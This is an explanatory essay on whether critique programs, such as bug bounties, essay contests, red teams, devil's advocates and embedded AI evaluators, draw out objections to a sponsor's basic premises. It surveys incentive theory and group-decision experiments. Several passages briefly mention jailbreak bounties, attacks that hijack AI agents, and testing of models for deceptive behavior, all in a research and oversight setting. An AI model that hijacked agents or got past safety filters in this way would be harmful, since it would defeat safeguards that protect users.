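# Do critique programs run by an organization elicit objections to its fundamental premises?

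## Critique programs and three levels of objection

A critique program is an arrangement in which an organization invites, appoints or pays people to find fault with it. Software companies pay strangers to find security flaws, armies assign officers to attack the army's own war plans, and some charitable funders offer prizes for essays that criticize their grantmaking. The organization running the program, called the sponsor, sets the rules and usually picks the judges. People who criticize by invitation may correct the sponsor's mistakes without ever questioning the beliefs on which its work depends. Some observers, however, think sweeping criticism is easy to welcome because nobody has to act on it, and that the criticism that hurts is a specific complaint about a particular decision.

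### The main kinds of program

A bug bounty is a standing offer, usually open to anyone, to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. The sponsor publishes a scope, which lists what the program will and will not accept. In March 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened a Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). Its scope includes text that hijacks one of the company's AI agents into taking a harmful action, provided the attack works at least half the time.

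An essay contest invites the public to compete for a prize by answering a question before a deadline, and judges rank the entries. Essays can rarely be marked valid or invalid the way bug reports can, so the results depend much more on the judges' taste.

A red team is a group that a sponsor asks to attack a system, plan or argument in order to expose its weaknesses. Military usage is broad, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) has such teams challenge an organization's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions". The AI industry uses the term more narrowly. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta complain that red teaming was meant to question a project before anyone approved it, but people now mostly use it to find flaws in models that companies have already built. Even the narrow sense is imprecise, because automated attacks blur the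 line between red teaming and ordinary safety benchmarks, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes.

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal regardless of personal belief, whereas authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the view they voice. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after the Yom Kippur War of 1973.

An outside evaluator is an independent organization that the sponsor allows to examine its work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators in AI have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. A deeper form began in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations to examine its safety work from the inside. One of them, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, published its terms in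 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site. OpenAI approves each staff member, rules on every request for more access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control of its report and will publish which of its requests OpenAI declined.

### Repair, strategy objection, premise objection

Suppose someone shows a company that users can bypass the filter that stops its chatbot from giving dangerous answers. This kind of criticism is a repair, which the company can meet by fixing something, in this case the filter, without changing its goals or assumptions. Companies pay for such criticism. In 2026 OpenAI raised its reward for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that defeats the company's whole biosafety challenge, from $25,000 to $50,000.

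In a second letter, the writer has no objection to selling a safe chatbot but argues that the company's test for release is too weak. This is a strategy objection, which accepts an organization's goal but disputes how the organization pursues it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) is a real example. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argued that outside evaluators had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Testing at that point could not have caught incidents such as the one that year involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was then preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. The argument can still be sound, and patching a filter would not address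 it.

The third letter says the company should not build such systems at all. This is a premise objection, which denies something the organization's existence or main activity depends on.

Criticisms can be sorted by what would change if the sponsor agreed with every word. Accepting the first letter would leave the company with the same product and plan, while accepting the second would change how it decides when to release, perhaps making the process slower and more expensive. If it accepted the third, it would have no chatbot. The rules of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty show how a program can build this sorting into its scope. A flaw outside the listed categories may still earn a reward, case by case, if it opens a direct path to user harm and comes with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The last condition comes close to requiring a repair. The second critic might meet it by proposing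 a particular new test, but the third has no discrete step to offer short of shutting the product down.

Critics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, have drawn a similar line between "shallow" and "deep" critique. Those words suggest a ranking of merit, which the three levels do not imply. A repair may prevent a catastrophe if it fixes a filter that keeps users from obtaining a working pathogen, and a premise objection may be a single careless sentence. The level of a criticism also does not determine how specific it is. "The whole industry is reckless" is a premise objection, but it is so vague that an executive can applaud it and then ignore it. "You released this model in June although your own testers asked for another month" does not challenge the premise, but somebody may lose their job over it. Anyone asking whether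 deep or specific criticism is harder to accept has to treat depth and specificity separately.

The level of an objection depends on whose activity is in question. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask, before a project starts, whether it needs AI at all. For a hospital that plans to install a chatbot for patients, that question raises an objection to strategy, since the hospital exists to treat people and can do so by telephone. For the firm that makes the chatbot, it raises an objection to a fundamental premise, since the firm has no business if enough customers answer no.

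A harder case is an AI company that describes its mission as making advanced AI safe for the world. Suppose a critic tells it to stop building advanced models. An employee who takes the mission statement literally can classify this as an objection to strategy, because the critic shares the company's goal and disputes the means. An employee who looks at the payroll, data centers and revenue will say that building models is what the company does. Under the definition used here, the critic's demand is a premise objection, because the definition covers an organization's main activity as well as its reason for existing. Otherwise, a sponsor with a noble enough mission statement could reclassify every premise objection as a disagreement about tactics, and then report that nobody had questioned its premises.

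Repairs alone can also support a premise objection. If outsiders defeat a safeguard every month for two years, someone who reads all the reports may conclude that no safeguard of this type will hold, and that a product which is acceptable only with such a safeguard should not exist. But each bounty hunter is paid for reporting one flaw, and nobody has the job of drawing the general conclusion unless the sponsor assigns it.

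### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Chris Argyris, a Harvard professor of business and education, drew the best-known version of this distinction. His *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991) illustrates it with a thermostat. A thermostat that turns on the heat whenever a room drops below 68 degrees is an example of what he called single-loop learning, because it corrects an error without changing the target. Double-loop learning would require a thermostat that could ask why it is set to 68 and explore whether another temperature might heat the room more economically.

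Argyris's thermostat example does not fit the three levels neatly. Pointing out a faulty sensor is an objection at the lowest level, since it calls only for a repair. Questioning the 68-degree setting is a strategy objection, because it still assumes that someone wants the room heated. A premise objection would be that the room should stay cold or that the building should be demolished. Elsewhere, Argyris describes questioning an organization's underlying objectives, which can include premise objections. Double-loop learning therefore covers both of the upper levels, so evidence that an organization is capable of it does not show which of the two the organization can manage.

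Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, wrote that organizations' learning is overwhelmingly single-loop, and that they design their quality controls, and even the audits of those controls, for that kind of learning. He described a large newspaper whose top managers were bitter rivals. Most of them insisted that the solution was a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system. A year after they got both, certain errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new system. The managers who had most loudly refused to discuss the rivalry admitted that the system had made anyone less likely to deal with it. If critique programs resemble quality controls, they should lead to repairs and may even help hide deeper problems.

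Another of his cases is closer to a critique program. A manager at a consulting firm met with his team to examine a project that he thought should have gone better. He brought in an outsider whom the team trusted, had the meeting taped, and said they could discuss anything, including his own conduct. The team spent about three hours on his failings, and he conceded several of them. When he asked what errors they might have made, they went back to blaming the clients and the managers, and the best suggestion any of them made was to "promise less" next time.

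Fear of the boss cannot explain much of this, since people did criticize the boss. Argyris attributed it to a habit of defensive reasoning in people who have seldom failed. His evidence is a set of cases, without a comparison group, from organizations that he studied and often advised, and at the newspaper he had predicted the disappointing result. The cases show that a sincere and well-prepared invitation can fail to bring out what it was meant to, but they do not establish how often that happens.

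### The four stages

A premise objection has an effect through a critique program only if the sponsor asks for it, someone submits it, the judges or managers reward it, and the organization acts on it.

Organizations ask for critique mostly through a program's scope and reporting forms. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's own teams generally make the first decisions about which areas outside red teamers will test. The outsiders can then widen or sharpen the list, and in exploratory campaigns they often get open-ended instructions. They usually report each finding in a set format, which commonly includes the prompt and the model's output, a category, a risk rating and notes on the context. A tester who concluded that the company should not release the model under any conditions could write that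 in the notes, but the other fields don't suit that objection. A sponsor may also want reports that one program's rules exclude. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty rejects jailbreaks, for example, but the company pays for some of them through separate private programs.

Critics submit an objection only if they have one, think it is worth their time, and expect no harm from making it. Submission failed in the case of the consulting team, where the manager asked for everything but the team held back the part that mattered most.

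Critique programs reward critics in different ways, such as bounties and essay prizes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers its outside assessors compensation that never depends on their results, which removes the most direct financial incentive to please the company. But OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and publication is a large part of the reward for a research organization.

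Outsiders can observe the action stage less often than any other. OpenAI made it unusually visible with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Outside assessors reviewed the company's method for estimating how dangerous the model could become if somebody retrained it for harm. OpenAI changed the procedure in response, published which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it declined the others. Those recommendations concerned how to run the study, so OpenAI's response is little evidence of what it would do with an objection to releasing such models at all. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without any such follow-up "performative", though they add that an organization need not fix every risk that its red team finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations may accomplish little if their findings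 have little influence on decisions.

Success or failure at one stage is weak evidence about the others. A prize for a premise objection shows that someone submitted one and that the judges admired it, but the sponsor may still change nothing. The absence of such a prize doesn't show that the judges were hostile. In a contest with 100 entries, five of them premise objections, judges who awarded ten prizes without regard to level would pass over all five about 58 percent of the time. To learn anything about the judges, one also needs the losing entries, and to learn about the critics, one needs some idea of the objections they thought of but did not submit.

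### What would count as success

Premise objections can be wrong. A vaccine manufacturer that invites criticism of every kind will hear that vaccines cause autism, which is false but challenges the basis of its business. A program that collected a thousand letters saying so would have elicited many premise objections and achieved nothing. Even good premise objections take time to consider. An organization that reopened the question of its own existence every week would get little else done, and a security team can reasonably keep that debate out of its bug reports. A successful program would bring forward a strong premise objection that the sponsor would otherwise have missed or dismissed, and the sponsor would then change course or give reasons that a critic could examine. The number of premise objections is a poor measure of this, and so is their novelty, since many are already public.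 Every AI company knows that some people want it to stop, but a program might still add a version of the argument that answers the company's standard replies.

The evidence comes in several forms, each with its own limitation. Economic theory can show what a critic who wants the reward has reason to submit under given rules, but not how many critics think that way. In experiments, researchers can separate the effect of an appointed critic from that of a sincere one because they decide which groups get which, but the volunteers do a short task with no career or life's work at stake. Historical cases allow researchers to trace one objection from the person who raised it to the decision it changed or failed to change. These cases are a skewed sample, because historians write about the disasters, and a challenger who quietly prevented one leaves little to write about. The records of bounties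 and suggestion schemes provide large samples, already filtered by scope and by what sponsors choose to release. Contest results are the closest evidence of what people say when someone asks them for fundamental criticism and pays for it, though they leave out people who read the announcement and decided not to enter.

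## Economic theory: what a paid critic has reason to submit

A critic may object to an organization's fundamental premises, know of a program that would read the objection, and still submit a fix that leaves those premises intact because the fix is more likely to earn money. Economists have modeled similar choices since the early 1990s, usually with employees and advisers rather than contest entrants.

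### Reporting to someone who already has an opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explained why workers might tell their supervisors what the supervisors already believe, even in a firm that would rather have the truth. The firm wants a worker to investigate a question but cannot observe the worker's effort or objectively measure the result. It therefore compares the worker's report with the supervisor's own rough impression of the answer. A close match suggests that the worker did the research, since two people who look at the same facts should reach similar conclusions, so the firm pays more for it. But the worker usually has some idea of what the supervisor thinks, and can earn the bonus by moving the report in that direction.

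Suppose a supervisor guesses that a new warehouse will cost $10 million, and the worker's research points to $14 million. If the worker has heard about the guess, reporting $12 million pays better than reporting the honest figure. This happens even if the supervisor is neither vain nor hostile to bad news, because the worker's report is judged against the supervisor's opinion.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay. Doing so keeps workers honest but gives them less reason to work hard. OpenAI makes a similar trade-off when it pays its outside assessors the same amount whatever they find.

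Essay judges are in the supervisor's position whenever no independent test can settle whether an essay is right. Entrants may know the sponsor's opinions better than many employees know their boss's, because sponsors tend to publish them. Cummins and Nyman (2013) modeled a tournament in which employees gather private information for an investment decision and the firm rewards them by rank. In their model, the rivalry can itself produce yes men, whose decisions agree too much with preconceived notions, and individual contracts ease the problem. The employees in the model choose investments rather than write criticism, so the result applies to essay prizes only by analogy. Appointing someone to check the judges may recreate the problem one level up. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel 1993) lists the creation of yes men among the problems with monitoring supervisors' decisions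 directly.

Still, if a contest's judges are told to reward surprise, agreement is no longer the way to win. Entrants would then have reason to slant their essays toward what the judges consider an interesting objection, which might well be an objection to a premise. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) also challenge the theory from within. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they showed that an optimal contract can get a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, conformity comes from a poorly designed reward, and a sponsor could in principle design a better one, though a prize for the best essay is far from an optimal contract.

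### The arithmetic of entering a contest

The size of the problem depends on the prizes and the odds of winning them. In a hypothetical example, a critic has a week to write one of two essays. The first proposes a repair and has a 30 percent chance of winning $5,000, so it is worth $1,500 on average. The second objects to a premise and has, by the critic's estimate, a 2 percent chance of winning the $20,000 grand prize, so it is worth $400. A critic who cares only about money would write the first. To make the two equally attractive, the sponsor would have to raise the grand prize to $75,000 or persuade the critic that the chance of winning it is 7.5 percent. Even with a $75,000 prize, a critic who needs the money might still choose the essay more likely to win.

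Suppose the critic also works in the sponsor's field and sees a 10 percent chance that the premise essay will cost them a later grant worth $20,000. That is an average loss of $2,000, whether or not the essay wins, and it turns the $400 gain into a $1,600 loss. The critic would now do better to spend the week doing nothing than to submit the premise objection, so allowing unlimited entries would not bring it in. To match the repair, the premise essay would need average winnings of $3,500, which would take either a $175,000 prize at the same odds or a 17.5 percent chance at the original prize. Anonymous entry removes the risk to the grant but leaves the original gap of $1,100.

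The 2 percent estimate matters more here than the size of the prize, and it is only the critic's guess. If the judges are more open than the critic thinks, the sponsor loses essays that its judges would have honored. The sponsor could address this by reserving the $20,000 for the best premise objection. If ten equally good entries competed, each would have a 10 percent chance of winning and an expected value of $2,000. That is more than the repair is worth, and the budget would stay the same. But a critic with a grant at stake would only break even, so for that critic the objection would still not beat the repair.

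### What a confident judge does with a good argument

The odds can be low even when judges are open-minded. Suppose a judge is 95 percent sure of each of 100 premises, and this confidence is well placed, so 95 are true and 5 are false. Suppose also that critics can produce a strong argument against 80 percent of false premises and 20 percent of true ones. They will then have strong arguments against 4 false premises and 19 true ones. When the judge reads one of these arguments, he or she should put the chance that the premise is false at 4 in 23, or about 17 percent.

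This judge has reasoned correctly and still thinks the essay is probably wrong. A judge who began undecided would, after reading the same essay, see an 80 percent chance that the premise is false. The confident judge would reach even odds only if the argument were 19 times more likely to arise when the premise is false than when it is true.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the judges' instructions. This essay loses if they must decide whether it convinced them, but if they must decide how far it moved them, it has more than tripled their doubt, which can be worth paying for. A funder about to spend $100 million on the premise would learn that its expected loss is about $12 million higher than it had thought.

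The effect of several essays also depends on whether anyone combines their arguments. A second independent argument of the same strength would raise the judge's doubt to 46 percent, and a third to 77 percent. But if each year's panel starts again at 95 percent confidence, three good essays in three years will leave each panel with only 17 percent doubt. Independence is a demanding condition, since three essays that restate one argument count roughly as one.

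This difficulty mostly doesn't arise with repairs. Suppose the judge is equally sure that a chatbot's filter works, and a critic submits a prompt that supposedly gets past it. The judge can try the prompt. If a forbidden answer would appear 99 percent of the time with a faulty filter and 0.1 percent of the time with a sound one, a single forbidden answer raises the judge's doubt from 5 percent to 98 percent, so the judge's starting opinion hardly matters.

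*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a general version of this contrast. Two people start with different estimates of some quantity and then see the same evidence. Each ends up at a weighted average of the evidence and their starting estimate. The evidence gets weight ρ, which is between 0 and 1 and rises with the evidence's precision, so a fraction 1 − ρ of the original disagreement remains. Two people who began 10 points apart end 1 point apart when ρ is 0.9, and 9 points apart when it is 0.1. Evidence against a sponsor's premises is usually closer to the second, less precise case.

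Actual judges may change their minds even less than this arithmetic allows. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who care about how the future looks to them and who choose how to interpret and recall bad news. In this model, one person's denial spreads to others when it harms them. Colleagues who have all staked their careers on one premise seem likely to develop this kind of shared denial.

### Paying for what someone can check

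Bug bounties avoid most of these problems of judgment by paying only for flaws that someone can verify. They have a different bias, which Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom explained with the example of teachers. Critics of paying teachers according to test scores argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out when these critics are right. In the most relevant version of the model, a worker divides attention between two equally tiring tasks, and so puts all of it into whichever task pays more. If the employer can measure only one task, only that task can earn a bonus, and even a small bonus draws all the worker's attention to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but can't measure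 courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even when the builder doesn't mind financial risk. The builder still does some work under a fixed price because the model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point.

A critic with 40 spare hours could look for ways to hijack a company's AI agent or examine whether the company should sell agents at all. Staff can check a hijacking by running the attack several times and counting how often it works, but they can't test the second critique this way. A program that pays per verified flaw therefore pays nothing for an objection to the premise, even if everyone at the company would like to read one. Among fixable flaws, it also favors quick work over slow work, since two small flaws that take a day each may pay more than a deep one that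 takes a month.

The model assumes that the same person could do either task, which is doubtful for many bounties. Someone who is good at breaking software may never have planned to write about whether the software should exist, in which case the bounty doesn't divert them from that question. For cases where the tasks do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the remaining tasks into another job with weaker ones. A sponsor could run a bounty for flaws and pay other people a fixed fee to examine its premises. But if the sponsor decides whom to rehire when the contract ends according to whose report it found sensible, the critic is in the same position as Prendergast's worker.

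### When opponents find better evidence

The theory covered so far gives a sponsor little reason to expect the people it pays to object to its fundamental premises. Two other models show how an organization can gain by employing people who argue against its views or hold the opposite ones.

Courts try to find the truth by relying on lawyers who each argue for one side. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers a reason why this can work better than hiring one impartial investigator, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a simple version of the model. A decision maker chooses between the status quo and a change in either of two opposite directions. For example, a charity might expand a program, cut it or leave it alone. Evidence for expanding and evidence for cutting may both exist, and looking for either takes effort that the charity cannot observe. The charity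 can tie an investigator's pay only to its eventual decision, because outsiders can verify a decision more easily than the quality of the evidence behind it.

When an impartial investigator finds evidence on both sides, the findings cancel out and the charity leaves the program alone, just as if the investigator had found nothing. Suppose searching for evidence on one side takes $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40 percent of the time (these numbers are again invented), and the investigator earns a bonus whenever the charity changes the program. Searching one side gives a 40 percent chance of the bonus, and searching the other side too raises it only to 48 percent, because sometimes both searches succeed and the findings cancel out. The bonus would have to be $12,500 to make the second search worthwhile, and the charity would pay $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of work.

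Suppose the charity instead hires two advocates, one to look for reasons to expand and one to look for reasons to cut, and pays each only if the decision goes that advocate's way. Each wins 24 percent of the time if both search, and never wins without searching. A bonus of about $4,170 is enough to motivate each to search, and the charity pays $2,000 in total on average. This supports hiring someone to attack a premise, especially in an organization that already employs many people to defend it.

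The result depends on assumptions that essay contests mostly violate. Advocates are paid when the decision changes, whereas an essay prize goes to the essay the judges prefer, even if the sponsor changes nothing. The result also assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, and that the decision maker follows the evidence in either direction. That last assumption is in doubt when the evidence bears on the sponsor's own existence. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, relaxes the assumption about pay by allowing payment for the information itself, and finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

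Beniers and colleagues also consider advocates who search one after the other. If the first has already found evidence for expansion, the second can at most persuade the charity to leave the program as it is, and the charity should pay the second advocate for that. A critique program built on this idea would reward a critic for getting the sponsor to postpone an expansion, even if the critic didn't win the sponsor over. The drawback is a slower decision or a less thorough search.

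Che and Kartik drop the bonus, so the adviser's pay does not depend on the findings. The adviser wants the same outcome as the decision maker but expects the facts to turn out differently, and both know this. The adviser can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Disagreement makes the adviser work harder for two reasons. First, the adviser hopes to persuade the decision maker. If the two start a distance μ apart, evidence is expected to close a share ρ of the gap, leaving (1 − ρ)μ, and the benefit of persuasion is the difference between the squares of the two gaps. With ρ at 0.5, an adviser who starts 2 points away gains 3 units, and one who starts 10 points away gains 75. Second, the decision maker knows the adviser may hide unwelcome findings and so treats silence as a bad sign, which gives the adviser a reason to look harder for evidence to show.

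The same disagreement also makes advisers hide more evidence. Che and Kartik prove that a decision maker choosing among advisers should still prefer one who disagrees at least a little to one who agrees. When evidence is of ordinary quality, the proof covers only small differences of opinion, but it extends to a given larger difference if the evidence is close enough to conclusive. A premise objector disagrees strongly with the sponsor and would work harder than a mild dissenter, but because conclusive evidence is rare on such questions, the theorem doesn't establish that the objector is the better hire.

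A public contest also weakens the incentive to look for evidence. The sponsor can't tell which readers of the announcement searched and kept quiet, so they lose nothing by staying silent. An in-house evaluator who owes a report is much closer to the adviser in the model. Keeping the final say helps the sponsor, because advisers in the model work harder when they still have to persuade the decision maker. An adviser who privately agrees with the decision maker has no motive to persuade, which is a reason to doubt that an assigned devil's advocate will work hard.

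### Critics who write from conviction

Many critics care about more than the prize money when choosing which essay to write. In the contest example, anyone who would give up more than $1,100 to have the sponsor read the premise objection will write it despite the worse odds. Including the career cost raises that threshold to $3,100. Both amounts are plausible, since people spend unpaid weeks on arguments they believe in, but the higher one would deter more of the critics who depend on the sponsor's field for a living.

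Che and Kartik distinguish two types of such critic. A zealot wants the decision to go a certain way and expects the evidence to support it, while a skeptic wants the same decision but doubts that the evidence will help. The zealot works harder, so a person who dislikes the sponsor and expects the facts to justify that dislike may investigate more thoroughly than a balanced reviewer, though judges have good reason to wonder what such a person left out. A prize may add little to this effort or even reduce it. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, analyze when payment strengthens a person's own motivation and when it displaces that motivation.

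Even sincere critics may not state their deepest objection, because they may care more about getting something changed. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision maker who can also reject them all. The adviser ranks the projects as the decision maker would, but does not share the decision maker's interest in doing nothing. When doing nothing is moderately attractive to the decision maker, the adviser leans toward the project that looks better, even if another would serve both of them more. By the same reasoning, a critic who believes that a charity should close its main program may propose an independent audit, because the trustees might agree to one. The sponsor would then receive a sincere, well-argued proposal for a repair, with no sign that the critic rejects the program's premise.

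## Experiments on appointed devil's advocates

A sponsor may prefer to appoint someone to object, because sincere critics may keep their deepest objection to themselves. Economic theory gives some reason to doubt that the appointee will try hard. Management researchers and psychologists have tested appointed critics for more than forty years, usually by giving small groups an invented problem and varying the source of the disagreement.

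### Methods that bring assumptions to the surface

In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) came closest to measuring whether groups question what they take for granted. They gave groups of business students a case about a company and asked for a strategy. Some groups talked until they reached a consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which half the members wrote a plan and listed its assumptions, the other half attacked it, and the planners revised it until everyone could accept the result. The remaining groups used dialectical inquiry, in which one half wrote a plan and the other half built a rival plan on the opposite assumptions. The two halves then debated which assumptions to keep and based a joint plan on those.

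Judges rated the groups' recommendations and assumptions. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did better than the consensus groups on both, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. The students in the consensus groups, however, were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more accepting of their group's decision.

Dialectical inquiry may have done better on assumptions because of its instructions. A devil's advocate can attack a plan's costs or timetable without questioning its assumptions, but the rival team in a dialectical inquiry has to write down the opposite of each assumption. Still, these assumptions concerned only the company's strategy. A plan to build a second factory, for example, might rest on the assumptions that demand would keep growing and that competitors wouldn't cut prices. The students' job was to advise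 the company, so a group could get top ratings without asking whether the company should be in business at all.

Later researchers disagreed about which method is better at improving assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complicated planning task with no clear right answer. This time the devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions, though they took longer to finish their plans. When members scored low on cognitive complexity (roughly, the number of distinct considerations a person weighs and connects), devil's advocacy led to worse recommendations and less equal participation than in the other groups. In a 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier laboratory results, Charles Schwenk also found support for devil's advocacy. People who received a recommendation with a critique of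 it made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. Schwenk found no reliable advantage of this kind for dialectical inquiry.

Some of the early results deserve little weight. Schweiger and Finger (1984) noted that much of the research used an artificial task in which people learn to predict a quantity from several imperfect cues. A ranking of the two methods based on such tasks may not apply to a company's planning meeting. Schweiger and Finger's own results also suggested that the order in which people received the material could affect the outcome.

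Structured conflict also seems to help experienced people. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Both conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus, and managers who used them re-evaluated their own assumptions more. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either conflict method outperformed their own members' average on both recommendations and assumptions. The critic may therefore help partly by drawing out knowledge and doubts that group members already have.

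Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, replaced the written case with a computerized business game so that they could observe decisions without relying on judges. They divided 16 groups of four students and 8 groups of four managers among devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry, consensus and a control condition. The dialectical inquiry groups spent significantly more on factories and research than any of the others. They took this as a sign of better long-term planning, but a larger factory budget is a better decision only if the factory is profitable. Participants were also more satisfied with the conflict methods than with consensus, the opposite of the 1986 result. Each method had only two groups of managers, so neither finding is much evidence about managers.

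Chanin and Simko doubted that a company could find people among its own staff who would contradict a plan completely, as dialectical inquiry requires. They expected its teams to offer alternatives that already shared the corporate viewpoint. In an experiment, the instructions require participants to reverse every assumption. A sponsor could give the same instruction, but it would still depend on its staff to notice the assumptions that everyone at the company shares. Chanin and Simko proposed having each team argue for the other team's plan, which might reduce parochial arguments but would not add an assumption that neither team had thought to write down.

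### Identical arguments from believers and appointees

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she tested them. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes two experiments that she and her colleagues published in 2001. In both, they kept the dissenter's arguments the same and changed only the reason for making them.

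In the earlier experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight ranges from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from a pilot test that people would favor a low award, and every participant chose less than $150,000. Each participant then saw votes and arguments attributed to the other three members, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. In one condition, the third agreed too. In the other two conditions, the third argued for high compensation, in one as a sincere opinion and in the other because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

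Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers coded whether each thought was the person's own or paraphrased from something they had read, and whether it supported the person's initial position. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position than those who faced the sincere dissenter. Appointing a critic to open people's minds may therefore lead them to bolster their existing views instead.

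One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed, which Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenter typed the same scripted objections in every group. The accomplice played either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants did not know the first advocate's own opinion, knew that the second privately agreed with the majority, and knew that the third believed the arguments. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

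Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and to more creative ones by a measure that combined quantity and quality. The experimenter's request to play devil's advocate removed this benefit, even when the advocate used the same words as the sincere dissenter and everyone knew that the advocate believed them. The three kinds of advocate did not differ significantly from one another, but this is the weaker result, because an experiment can easily miss a modest effect. More solutions, or more balanced thoughts, also don't guarantee a better decision. A participant in the injury case could have considered both sides carefully and still awarded the same low sum.

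In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere opponent might be persuaded and might also be right, so people have a reason to work out where they disagree. If this explanation is correct, a red team whose members attack a plan because it is their job may be taken less seriously than one employee who thinks the plan is a mistake.

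The experiments don't show whether the same problem affects sincere critics who answer a sponsor's invitation. Nemeth gave the appointed advocates both a role and a position to defend, whereas people who enter an essay contest usually choose what to criticize. Judges have more reason to believe that such an essay states the writer's real opinion, although the prize gives them a different reason to doubt it. Testing this would require giving judges the same essay with different accounts of why the author wrote it.

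Nemeth told Schlitz about one substitute for a sincere dissenter that she thought came close. At Finchwood Capital, an investment firm, people who have decided to buy a stock must then spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and answer questions about it. This takes far more work than ten minutes of role-play. But the example comes from one firm and has no comparison group, and people arguing against buying one stock are not questioning whether the firm should pick stocks at all.

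### Groups whose members already disagree

Nemeth's dissenters followed a script, but Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey created real disagreement by grouping people according to the options they favored. For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), they recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations, asked each person which of the available options they favored, and formed 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members favored the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate.

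The researchers then measured how far each group sought information that supported its favorite option. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than an appointed advocate did. The researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who discover that a colleague disagrees become less sure of themselves and more willing to look at contrary evidence. The participants were employees from many organizations, which makes the result easier to apply to a sponsor than one from a student sample.

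A sponsor could use this finding by changing who attends a meeting instead of assigning someone a role. That works well for objections to strategy, since employees of the same charity can disagree about which program deserves more money. It is harder for objections to the premise, because charities mostly attract staff who believe in their mission. Everyone available for a meeting may accept the premise, and a real opponent would then have to come from outside.

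Appointed advocates may still be useful when some disagreement already exists. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined the tendency to keep investing in a course of action that is losing money. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three, some whose members shared a preference and some whose members differed, and appointed a devil's advocate in some groups of each type. Over several decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate. Perhaps the formal role helped members with doubts keep raising them after the first decision.

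This experiment is more relevant to objections about premises than most, because organizations that have spent years on a belief have also invested in it. But the participants' commitment lasted only for a series of decisions in a laboratory. Cutting back is also not always the right response to losses, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether their groups behaved rationally.

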